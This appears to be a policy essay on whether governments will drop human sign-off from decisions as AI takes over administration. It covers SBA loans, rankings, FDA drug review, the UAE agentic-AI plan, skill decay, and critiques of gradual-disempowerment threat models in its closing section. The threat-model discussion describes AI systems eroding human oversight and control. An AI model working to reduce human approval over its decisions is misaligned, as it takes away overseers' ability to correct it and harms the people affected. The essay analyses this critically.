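Auditors contributed a lot to this. The waived checks had protected the government's own money, and watchdogs with the right to publish were adding up the losses. At Michigan's unemployment agency and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, mistakes brought in money at claimants' expense, and both practices lasted until courts or outside authorities intervened. This suggests that a shortcut is more likely to become permanent when its errors harm individuals rather than the treasury, though two programs in countries with strong auditors can't establish a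 rule.

SBA also appears to have learned from experience. It estimates that fraud stayed well below 1 percent in two relief programs it launched in 2021 for entertainment venues and restaurants.

Payment accuracy has recovered more slowly than the rules. In 2021 DWP planned to cut the Universal Credit overpayment rate to 6.5 percent by 2027–28. By July 2024 it no longer expected fraud and error to return to pre-pandemic levels within four years (Dunton, 2024, *DWP*).

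One of SBA's repairs also reduced the role of human judgment. On 10 August 2020 it told loan officers to decline automatically any application that the software had flagged for certain reasons, such as suspicious online activity or an email address in someone else's name. The instruction was understandable, because officers had been ignoring the warnings, but it meant that the software in effect refused applications that an officer could previously have approved. Honest applicants could ask for reconsideration and send more documents, and only then did a person judge the case. Of all the changes in 2020, this one looks most like a step from full human approval toward none.

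### Why emergency software is hard to withdraw

When an agency waives a form, the rest of the process usually stays as it was. The agency can end the waiver by issuing a memo with an end date, and the people who used to read the form can start reading it again.

Software that an agency installs in a crisis changes the process around it. SBA raised the value of its processing contract from $100 million to $600 million in April 2020 and to $850 million in August. It also closed off other ways to apply. The agency contacted about 40,000 people who had applied by post, email or fax, and more than 90,000 whose applications were stuck in its old website, and urged them to apply again through the contractor's system. To withdraw that system in July, an official would have needed another way to handle 14 million applications.

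After the emergency, the agency may still lack the reviewers to restore human approval, because it bought software instead of hiring them, and the reviewers it has will be out of practice. Applicants get used to quick answers. If staff didn't keep deciding a share of cases the old way, critics of the system have nothing to compare it with. Unlike a waived form, an AI system can also take on new tasks through an update.

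One advantage of software here is that it can record every decision. The SBA's records fell short of this, because more than 1,100 loans listed the borrower's name as "Uber".

### Letting the machine take the first step

In *The Agentic State*, Luukas Ilves and his co-authors argue that requiring human approval in a fast-moving emergency may do more harm than it prevents. They say attackers already use AI to automate and scale their attacks, while governments rely on separate command structures and manually updated dashboards. They want AI to begin the response before people have time to react, as automated defences against denial-of-service attacks already do. The software would also raise alert levels, send out repair teams, answer requests for help and handle the first public announcements, under officials' supervision. Ilves and his co-authors concede that the shift may be uncomfortable,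 but say that those who let machines take the first step "will gain an edge" and have more attention left for hard thinking under pressure. A later version of the paper describes agents that mobilize resources within seconds of detecting threats.

The paper is right that AI should act without waiting for approval when an attack moves too fast for people, especially if an official can quickly undo the response. If a filter blocks some innocent visitors for ten minutes, somebody can unblock them. A repair crew sent to the wrong substation loses an afternoon. But a mistaken evacuation notice may get people hurt on the roads before anyone withdraws it. The paper's list includes these actions or similar ones, and only some of them are safe to take first and check afterwards.

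An automatic first step can also help fraudsters if they learn how it works. Some got past SBA's software by changing their bank details after it had checked them.

Ilves and his co-authors raise the most serious objection themselves. They ask how to stop automated defences from escalating a crisis, for instance by misreading an opponent's intent or answering an ambiguous signal with countermeasures. Suppose one country's system mistakes a neighbour's faulty network scanner for an attack and cuts off the neighbour's traffic. The neighbour's system treats the cut as hostile and blocks payments in return. Both governments could be in a serious dispute before an official in either capital has read the first alert, even though both systems worked as designed.

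The paper leaves the question open, but suggests that governments may need shared rules of engagement or even treaties. A simpler precaution is to let software act alone inside the government's own networks, where officials can reverse what it does, and to require an official's approval before it acts against other networks. Approval slows the response, but the delay gives both sides time to find out that the scanner was faulty.

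### Expiry dates and later checks

A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so people who want to keep an emergency shortcut have to argue for it. The CARES Act allowed SBA to make its pandemic disaster loans only until the end of 2020. The deadline gave Congress an occasion to revisit the program. In December it extended the lending and, in the same law, restored a check by lifting the ban on tax transcripts.

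Renewal can also become a formality. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave sixteen surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

The danger is greater with AI, because an agency may have no human reviewers left when an emergency permission expires. Legislators must then choose between renewing the system and creating a backlog, and they will probably renew it. An expiry date is more credible if it also covers the supplier's contract and if officials keep deciding some cases without the software throughout the emergency. Those officials stay in practice, and legislators can compare their error rate with the software's when they vote.

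The other common answer is to check decisions afterward, which works only if someone can still undo them. In 2020, SBA's Inspector General asked the agency to review every loan whose bank account had changed, but the agency agreed to review only a sample. A copy of federal audit records from May 2026 still lists the recommendation as open, and most of any stolen money must be gone by then.

Later checks also tend to examine approvals and not refusals. All three of the Inspector General's main findings concerned loans that SBA had approved. SBA cited its 5.1 million rejected applications as proof that its controls worked. Some of those applicants were presumably honest businesses that the software misjudged, and an audit of approved loans would not include them. A review of an emergency AI system should include a random sample of its refusals, because an owner whose business closed for lack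 of a loan may see no point in appealing.

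## Whether governments compete by dropping human approval

Budget cuts and emergencies can push a government to drop human approval whatever other governments do. Competition could also lead a government to dismiss reviewers it knows are worth their cost, because a neighbour has dismissed its own and is attracting firms, investment or admiration as a result. That would be a race to the bottom in the strict sense, which happens only under fairly specific conditions.

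### Two governments and one approval step

Suppose two governments compete for the same firms, and each can keep human sign-off or drop it. Let g be the direct gain from faster decisions, such as shorter waits and lower staff costs. Let b be the advantage a faster government takes from a slower rival, for instance when a firm moves across the border. Let e be the harm from extra errors and lost trust when no human signs off.

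If both governments keep sign-off, each gets 0, the baseline. If only one drops it, that government gets g + b − e and its rival loses b. If both drop it, neither is faster, so each gets g − e. The table gives one government's result when g is 2, b is 3 and e is 4.

| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival drops sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep sign-off** | 0 | −b = −3 |
| **Drop sign-off** | g + b − e = 1 | g − e = −2 |

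If the rival keeps human sign-off, a government that drops it gets 1 instead of 0. If the rival has dropped it, a government that also drops it gets −2 instead of −3. In this prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by dropping sign-off whatever the other does, but when both drop it, each gets −2 instead of the 0 it would get if both kept it.

In both columns, dropping sign-off beats keeping it by g + b − e, so a government drops it whenever e is smaller than g + b. When both drop it, they are worse off only if g − e is negative, meaning e is larger than g. A race to the bottom therefore occurs only when e lies between g and g + b, here between 2 and 5.

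If e is 1, both governments drop sign-off and each gains 1. From outside, this would look just like a race, with one government following another, but both would be right to do it. If e is 6, a government that drops sign-off alone gets −1, so both keep it. The dangerous range of e widens as b grows. If b is zero, there is no race, and each government only has to decide whether speed is worth more than the errors.

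Governments can also misjudge e. If e is really 6 but both governments believe it is 4, both drop sign-off and each loses 4, although neither would have done so with the right figure. If they believe e is 1, they would drop sign-off even without a rival. Australia's government made this second kind of mistake with Robodebt, which cost it money instead of saving any.

The remedy depends on whether governments are mistaken about e or trapped by competition. A government that discovers that e is 6 can restore sign-off on its own, since it loses 3 by keeping sign-off against a faster rival and 4 by dropping it. If e is 4, a government that knows this is still worse off restoring sign-off alone, so it would need an agreement with its rival.

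A government bears only part of e, because most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the claimant. If errors cause a loss of 6 to residents but only 1 to the government's own budget and reputation, it will drop sign-off even without competition from other governments.

### Who can leave

For most government decisions, b is probably close to zero. A café owner who wants six tables on the pavement won't move to another city to get the permit a week earlier. Someone claiming unemployment benefit can't apply to another country that decides faster, and a driver can't choose who fines him. The cases described so far, from Dutch student grants to Michigan's fraud findings, all concern people like these, and budgets and convenience are enough to explain those cases.

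Some applicants can choose between governments. Investors decide where to register a company, graduates decide where to live, and drug makers decide which regulator to approach first. Small jurisdictions have the most to gain relative to their size, because a few hundred new companies make a visible difference to their revenue. But these applicants care about more than the speed of approval. An investor planning to run a factory for twenty years probably won't choose a country because it issues a licence in one day instead of ten. She may prefer a country where an official has examined the licence and a court is unlikely to cancel it later, in which case b might even be negative for her.

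Governments may also compete for prestige. *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* (Fox, 2000) distinguishes races to the bottom and to the top from a "race to be the model for the world". A government can win admiration by being the first to run on AI, but only one can be first, and a government that would be tenth loses little by waiting another year. Prestige explains why one government starts, but it gives the others a rather weak reason to follow.

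In security, b can be very large, because an adversary who acts first may do irreversible damage. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), told a panel in Dubai that a country which accepts limits loses out if its adversary refuses them. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he was talking about international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. His reasoning also applies to defence against cyber attacks but not to trade licences, although a minister who hears it often enough may start to apply it to them too.

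### How often regulatory races happen

For decades, economists and lawyers have looked for races to the bottom, mostly in rules about labour, pollution, companies and banks. *Regulatory Races*, a survey of this literature by Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), argues that a race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to shape their rules to influence those moves. It found that both happen only in rare circumstances. Much more often, political pressures inside each place produce a patchwork of rules, and people and firms sort themselves among them. When rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonization or imitation than a race.

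Lamoreaux writes in *Antitrust Regulation* that the survey began with a question she asked the American congressman Barney Frank at a conference in 2008. Frank had described how effectively businesses resisted new rules by saying they would have to move elsewhere. She asked whether Congress had any way of assessing those threats, and he replied that it needed scholars for that. The survey found that such moves were rare. It also found that the most famous example of a race, in which New Jersey set off a competition among American states for company charters in 1889, was overstated.

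This matters because a government acts on its estimate of b. With g at 2 and e at 4, as before, a government that thinks b is 3 will drop sign-off, expecting to gain 1. If b is really 1, it loses 1 even while no other government has dropped sign-off. Firms that want quick approvals and companies that sell the software both have an incentive to overstate b.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom challenge the idea, but some legal scholars still take it seriously. Swire, an American law professor, accepts many of the criticisms but argues that competition among states would fail badly if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. If he is right, races may be rare partly because national minimums and treaties prevent them. No international minimum requires an official to sign a permit, so the rarity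 of past races is somewhat weaker evidence that governments won't compete by dropping human approval.

Competition can also discourage a government from adding an approval step, which is hard to see. In environmental policy, "regulatory chill" means that fear of losing business keeps a government from tightening its rules. The equivalent for AI would be a government that never requires human sign-off for a new kind of decision because its neighbours don't. A count of abolished approval steps would miss this case, because there was never a step to abolish.

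Competition can also pull standards towards the average. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that American states tend to settle on mainstream rules, partly because companies want familiar regulation and partly because states with unusual rules risk federal intervention. On this view, a government that removed human approval would gain little from firms until several others had done the same.

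### When trade raises standards

Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that free trade often strengthens health and environmental standards. He called this the California effect, after that state's strict rules on car exhaust. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains how it works. A large, strict market can keep out products that fail its standards, so exporters redesign their products to get in. They then want the same standard at home, because one design is cheaper to make than two and because local competitors who never exported will struggle to comply. In the 1980s, German car makers were already building cars for the American market, which strengthened their government's support for stricter emission rules across the European Community.

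Perkins and Neumayer tested the idea on car emission standards in developing countries. Standards tended to be stricter in countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards, and in countries with more foreign investment in their car industry. Earlier statistical studies, which mostly used total trade instead of trade in the regulated product, had given mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer's findings are correlations, and both papers concern standards for products that firms ship abroad.

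Most official decisions apply only within the country, so foreign customers have no interest in how a city approves café tables. But other governments decide whether to accept a country's passports, drug approvals and food-safety certificates, and they can stop if errors mount. If a country lets software issue passports without human approval and criminals learn to fool it, its citizens may lose visa-free entry elsewhere, a heavy and very visible penalty. This gives the government an incentive to keep human approval for passports that it doesn't have for welfare benefits. That incentive may be tested in the UAE, where passports will be among the first services on Mira, a planned AI assistant, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

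### A ranking that rewarded fewer steps

Governments can also compete for position in rankings. From the early 2000s the World Bank published an Ease of Doing Business ranking, which eventually covered about 190 economies. The Bank scored them partly on the procedures, days and fees needed to start a company or get a construction permit. Removing an approval step could improve a government's score, and any country that rose in the ranking pushed others down.

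*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that states changed their business regulations after the World Bank began ranking them publicly, even though the Bank had no authority over those rules. Some also reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to improve their rank. India campaigned for years across several ministries, then began ranking its own states in the same way. It rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The paper also describes an experiment with American portfolio managers that tested whether rankings influence investors' attitudes. Attitudes may not lead to actual investment, but politicians evidently believed that the ranking mattered, and that belief was enough to change their behaviour.

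The World Bank's ranking measured something useful. Many of the steps that governments removed were pointless stamps, and the people who had to collect them were surely glad. But the ranking measured how many days a procedure took much better than it measured the purpose of each step, so an office could improve by the same amount whether it dropped a careful check or a pointless stamp. The World Bank stopped publishing the ranking in 2021, after an inquiry found that staff had altered data, including some that raised China's position.

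Rankings come closer than anything else in the record to a mechanism that could spread the removal of human approval. Prestige otherwise rewards mainly the first government to act, but with a ranking, every government can lose prestige each year. Rankings of AI adoption and digital government already exist. A country that lets software decide without approval could immediately gain on measures of speed, while wrongful refusals would not show up in those measures.

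### How rivalry sped up American drug approval

For many years the United States was slower than its rivals to approve new drugs, and the delay is well studied. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked, and not only that it was safe. Reviews became much longer. In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that, of the drugs available in both countries, about twice as many had reached British patients first. Critics began to speak of a "drug lag", and in the 1980s people with AIDS joined the drug companies in demanding faster decisions.

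American and European drug regulators had reason to race each other to approve medicines. Companies could choose where to apply first, American patients could see which medicines Europeans were getting, and people died because of delays. Vogel (2015) treats American and European regulation of medicines as a case of governments learning from each other, or failing to.

In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress kept FDA approval rather than letting companies certify their own drugs. Companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. It added roughly 600 staff in the first five years. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would finish 90 percent of standard reviews within twelve months and 90 percent of priority reviews within six. The agency had to give an answer by the deadline, but that answer could be a refusal or a list of problems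 to fix.

*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) compared approvals between 2001 and 2010. The median first review took 303 days at the FDA and 366 days at its European counterpart. Of the new drugs approved in both the US and Europe, about 64 percent were approved in the US first. The US had previously lagged behind Europe, and it reversed that lag while keeping human sign-off.

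Hiring more reviewers is a third option in the two-government model. If a government can match a faster rival by spending c on reviewers, its results are the same as if it had dropped sign-off, but with c in place of e. It should therefore hire whenever c is less than e, the loss from the errors that reviewers prevent. If g is 2 and c is 1, two governments that both hire each end up with 1, which is better than where they started. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews got faster as the FDA's drug center gained staff, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for them.

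In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a review deadline, and that those drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. In the first published version, their odds of withdrawal were about five times as high, but there were so few withdrawals that the plausible range ran from just above one to nearly 28. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals increased before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

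Deadline pressure seems to explain this result better than the difficulty of the drugs does. Difficult drugs may take longest to review and so end up near the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer. A reviewer with an unresolved doubt in month eleven has to decide whether it is worth missing the date, and probably sometimes signs the approval with less examination than she would otherwise have done.

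Overall, the bargain was probably a good one. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The General Accounting Office found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was nearly the same for those approved from 1985 to 1992 (about 3.1 percent) and in the following eight years (3.5 percent).

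How far other agencies can copy this depends on c. The FDA reviews a modest number of new drugs a year, and each can earn its maker a fortune, so companies tolerate an application fee that now exceeds $4 million. An office that decides benefit claims can't charge claimants for reviewers. If the hypothetical licensing office had to review ten times as many cases, it would need 900 more people, and fees from café owners would pay for few of them. The American solution suits decisions that are few and valuable, which are also the ones governments are most likely to compete over.

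### The UAE's two-year plan

No government has announced a more ambitious program of automated government than the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

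The UAE government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on how quickly they adopt the new methods and how well they carry them out. It hasn't published a ranking, but officials have other reasons to hurry. The plan links AI training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews, according to *Al Gergawi* (2026) from the state news agency WAM. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have set themselves targets of 75 percent instead of 50 and offer awards for the best agents, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

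This makes ministries within one government compete with each other. For a minister, b is the standing he loses if his ministry is slower than the others, and his employer has deliberately made that loss large. The harm from hasty automation falls mainly on the people who use the services. So the model's conditions may hold much more clearly between two Emirati ministries than between the UAE and any other country.

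The role people will keep is less clear. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that in August the officials in charge adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables". Al Olama said that about 70 percent of services can tolerate some use of AI, and that the government isn't considering the other 30 percent for AI because a mistake there would be too serious. He called decisions that could affect a person's livelihood "a red line". He compared the permissions for agents with those in banks, where one employee enters a large payment and another must approve it. Every federal agent will have to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems will audit the logs. If an agent harms someone, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

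These are sensible safeguards, and the red line is stronger than anything the American officials in earlier sections proposed. How much it protects people depends on where it is drawn. Work permits are among the first services planned for Mira, and few documents matter more to a foreign worker's livelihood. The red line is respected if the assistant only collects the papers and an official decides, but not if software refuses a renewal because it can't read the employer's filing. The ministries' target of 75 percent is also higher than the 70 percent of services marked on the map as able to tolerate AI. The figures may not measure the same thing, since a ministry's operations include a lot of internal paperwork, but a target above the estimate of what is safe creates pressure to raise the estimate.

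Progress so far has been more modest than the announcements suggested. The first federal agents, launched in May, help staff with procurement, tax audits, customer enquiries and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The tax agent checks data, and the customer agent finds information for employees. None of the agents obviously replaces an official's approval.

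Individual emirates make more of the automatic decisions. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi feature that renews certain licences before they expire, without an application. In July, Ajman completed what it called the country's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of the 16 rely on a system for matching payments. Almost all of these services are renewals, payments and connections, where the customer wants the request granted and the facts are already in a database. Agencies usually drop human approval for such cases first, and dropping it there does the least harm.

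The wording has softened too. In May the plan promised to make complex decisions ten times faster, a 90 percent cut in time. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November aims to cut the time for operations and strategies by at least 50 percent, and it refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The two targets may cover different work. The strategy also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 percent, but nobody can check this without knowing how accurate the output is today.

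The UAE's leaders often talk about being first. Sheikh Mohammed wants the government to be "the fastest, the most efficient", and The National's *Moving early on AI put UAE at front of digital race* (2026) lists the international rankings the country leads. This fits the race Fox describes, to be the model for the world. The evidence for a race over investment is weaker. The Cabinet reviewed foreign investment at the same meeting in November and heard that the country ranked ninth in the world for inflows in 2025, but those investors came before any of the agents existed. Leaders also give ordinary reasons, such as lower costs, and they hope that 80,000 trained employees can do the work of 800,000. No official announcement names a rival whose faster approvals forced the UAE to act.

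### Approval in seconds in Chinese cities

In 2018 Shenzhen, the technology center in southern China, began to approve some applications automatically, starting with residence registration for new graduates. Registration determines where a person in China can use many public services, and it used to require several visits and an official's decision. In the new procedure, the applicant fills in an online form, and software compares it with education and police records and approves it within seconds if everything matches. The city calls this *miaopi*, or "approval in seconds". It later extended the procedure to business registration and other routine services, and several other Chinese cities introduced automatic approvals.

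At the time, Chinese cities were openly competing for graduates with housing subsidies and easier registration, because a young, educated population helps a city's economy. Graduates can move, so b was as large as it can be in routine administration. If governments ever drop human sign-off because of rivalry, one would expect them to do it here.

Probably no one lost by it, though. A database is better than a tired official for checking whether someone holds a degree. Here e was small, probably smaller than g, and even a city without rivals would have had good reason to make the same change. Much like the Dutch student grants computer, the system applied fixed rules, so it could approve people who qualified without judging anyone's character or need. The case doesn't show what Chinese cities will do when software can handle applications that require judgment.

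It is also hard to tell why other cities followed. Some may have feared losing graduates, but a city could also adopt Shenzhen's method because Beijing approves of it. Chinese central authorities regularly test a reform in one city and recommend it to the rest, and since about 2018 they have also evaluated cities on how easily businesses can operate there. Carruthers and Lamoreaux would probably count adoption encouraged by Beijing as imitation or harmonization.

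### Who is following

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former minister for digital transformation, expect the UAE's plan to spread. In an article published soon after the April announcement, they called the plan "reckless" and warned that other governments "will feel pressure to follow suit" because the UAE promotes itself as an example of digital government for the whole world. They also wrote that speed of adoption "is a vendor's metric" and that a government owes its citizens a duty of care.

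The paper's best evidence shows how much automated decisions can harm the people affected. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms that cut disabled people's home care by 20 to 50 percent. These cases don't show that one government copies another, because the Netherlands, Australia and the American states each automated for their own reasons, usually to save money or catch fraud, and none did so to keep up with a faster government.

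There is no clear case yet of a government dropping an approval step because the UAE did. The UAE's plan is less than a year old, so this is weak evidence either way. Officials elsewhere who want fewer humans in the loop give other reasons. Ankur Saini of the US Transportation Department cited what companies were already doing, and Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department cited staff cuts. Changes to British and European data law are closer to an example of competition, since their supporters often appeal to competitiveness, but they loosen limits on automation in general and don't remove any particular approval step. When Al Olama described the control tower in Dubai, Mark-Alexandre Doumba of Gabon, the minister beside him on the panel, called for countries to coordinate rules on which decisions agents may make without a human.

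Governments are more likely to drop human approval because they copy each other than because they compete for firms. A minister who sees licences renewed automatically in Abu Dhabi may want the same at home. Suppliers will be glad to help. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the UAE signed up 17 national and international AI partners in November, and the international ones can sell elsewhere what they build there. Governments that copy the UAE can at least do so selectively. They could adopt the automatic renewals and the red line on livelihoods without assessing ministers by speed.

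If governments were really competing, cabinet papers would mention a rival's approval times, governments would drop human approval mainly in services for people who can move elsewhere, and a government would restore it soon after its rival did. Company registration in the Gulf is a good place to look for this, because the free zones there compete for the same foreign firms. Ajman's free zones authority already has an AI assistant that takes an investor from a business idea to a licence in a single conversation. If neighbouring zones soon offer the same, their managers will have to explain whether an official still checks investors' identities.

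## Whether the loss of human approval feeds on itself

Even without pressure from rival governments, each removal of human approval could make another more likely within the same agency, until officials decide almost nothing. This claim is easy to confuse with the much weaker one that removals are hard to undo.

Suppose an office drops reviewers who cost $10 million a year because it thinks their work is worth $9 million. Errors later rise, and review would now be worth $11 million. An office that still had its reviewers would keep them, but this one won't bring them back if recruiting and training a new team adds the equivalent of $3 million a year. The same is true whenever review is worth between $10 million and $13 million. This makes the removal hard to reverse, but the loss feeds on itself only if it also makes the office more likely to remove other human approvals.

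### How one removal could lead to another

Suppose the invented licensing office, which has 100 reviewers for 3,000 cases a day, lets software decide most cases and keeps ten reviewers for the rest. Those ten rarely see an ordinary case, so they forget how to judge one, and nobody trains newcomers. Applicants notice that answers arrive in minutes and apply more often, until the office decides 30,000 cases a day. Because no person has to apply the rules by hand, managers add more complicated ones, such as a clearance for café tables that varies with the street, the hour and the season. If a scandal then forces the office to restore full human review, it needs 1,000 reviewers who understand those rules. Without a scandal, the easiest course is to give the software the remaining cases too.

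A shortage of experienced reviewers would slow the return of human approval. If each experienced reviewer can train two newcomers a year, 100 reviewers can become 1,000 in a little over two years, while ten need more than four.

Removing human approval accounts for only part of the cost of restoring it. If applications would have risen tenfold anyway, the office would have needed 1,000 reviewers just to keep full review. The loss feeds on itself only through the lost skill, the extra rules and the applications that the faster service attracted.

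### How quickly people lose skill

Researchers have measured the loss of skill better than any other link in the feedback loop. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles and found that people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse after more than a year without practice. They lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

Airline pilots show a similar split. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and steer, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew tended to keep these skills better,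 which suggests that retaining them depends a good deal on what a supervisor does while supervising.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods a few months apart and did not assign doctors at random. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

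Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Compared with pupils who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly but scored 17 percent lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

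None of these people were officials deciding cases. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the nearest match, an accounting firm whose staff had come to rely on software that handled clients' fixed assets. When the firm stopped using it, the staff found that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it confidently, and they had to relearn it, which they did. So there is fairly good evidence that people lose skill within months or years, but it doesn't suggest that the loss is permanent.

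### Arguments for a spiral

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that governments have served their citizens mainly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials could also refuse an order or soften a rule. As AI takes over this work, a state needs people less and has less reason to serve them. The paper also predicts that AI-drafted law will become too complex for people to follow without more AI, and that companies that profit from automation will lobby for more of it.

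An organisation that expects AI to take over a task has less reason to train people for it, so a shortage of trained people can begin to develop before any software arrives. That shortage then makes the automation necessary. For example, an agency might cancel this year's caseworker training because AI agents are due next year.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they think these laws will mostly be stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value lost by following it.

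Nearly all of this is argument. Their main evidence about states is an analogy with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and citizens take less part in politics. They propose measures of lost human influence, such as the role of AI in legal processes, but report no results. Their claim that organisations which resist automation will be displaced fits firms better than benefits agencies because, as the two-government model implies, a slow agency loses no claimants to a faster one.

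*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains a shorter version. Once AI sets the pace of business, they write, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills to take back command, and switching the systems off becomes as damaging as shutting down the power grid. Each step is a small, seemingly sensible decision that saves time or money. The paper offers no model or data for this sequence. The comparison with the power grid is also awkward, because people can't do without the grid, yet engineers in control rooms still make decisions about it every day. An agency could likewise depend completely on its software and still require an official to approve refusals.

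*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, shares two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, with *Gradual Disempowerment*. It conjectures that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In a benefits office, a caseworker who accepts the software's drafts unread will close more files than a colleague who reads them. If the office promotes people by output, its future managers will be those who deferred most. The paper adds that deference isn't harmful in itself, which is right, since the drafts may be good.

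### What the models assume

A spiral also appears in a mathematical model by Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. In the model, crises lead institutions to delegate more decisions to AI, and delegation wears down people's capacity to contest what the AI recommends. If C is that capacity and D is the share of decisions delegated, then

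C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people don't use the capacity)

When everything is delegated and human capacity goes unused, that capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo's simulation passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a register for contesting decisions, delay that point to between 25 and 35 years.

The model has a point of no return because its equation leaves out rebuilding. The figure in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but cannot rise, however many people an agency hires. The model was supposed to show whether agencies rebuild lost capacity, but it assumes they don't. Sahoo tried slower and faster rates of erosion and found a threshold each time, but changing the rates doesn't test this assumption. If an agency rebuilt a tenth of its original capacity every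 year by training people, its capacity would settle at 0.10/0.17, or about 59 percent of the original level, even at the 17 percent rate of loss.

The data behind the model are also weak. One source for how fast unused skills fade is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about short-term memory rather than skills. To check the model, Sahoo uses US federal budgets in which AI played no part. He reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He gives the 2007 figure as about 86 percent of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year exceeded $2 trillion.

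*AI Governance under Political Turnover*, by Andrew Peterson, better explains how volume changes the rules. The central constraint in its model is that an agency cannot send people more cases than they can review. Suppose reviewers can handle 5 percent of the agency's cases. If a quarter of all cases go through the AI system, the agency can send one in five of those to a person. If all cases go through it, the agency can send only one in twenty. The agency then has to write more standard rules to decide the rest without a person.

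In Peterson's model, when the pressure to automate ends, a well-meaning government repairs part of the system and stops once further repair costs more than it is worth. As with the $10 million review team, some of the loss of human approval therefore persists, but it does not feed on itself. Peterson predicts partial rollbacks after crises but has no data to test this.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) offers some evidence about a different step in this feedback loop. In Ming China, after an emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document that reached the throne. The emperor could rewrite the reply in red ink but usually approved it. Niu thinks AI drafting tools put officials in the same position, where they still sign but the judgment happens earlier. Niu also thinks these systems deal with mistakes internally, so fewer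 become public. If so, an agency could keep removing checks because nobody outside learns what went wrong.

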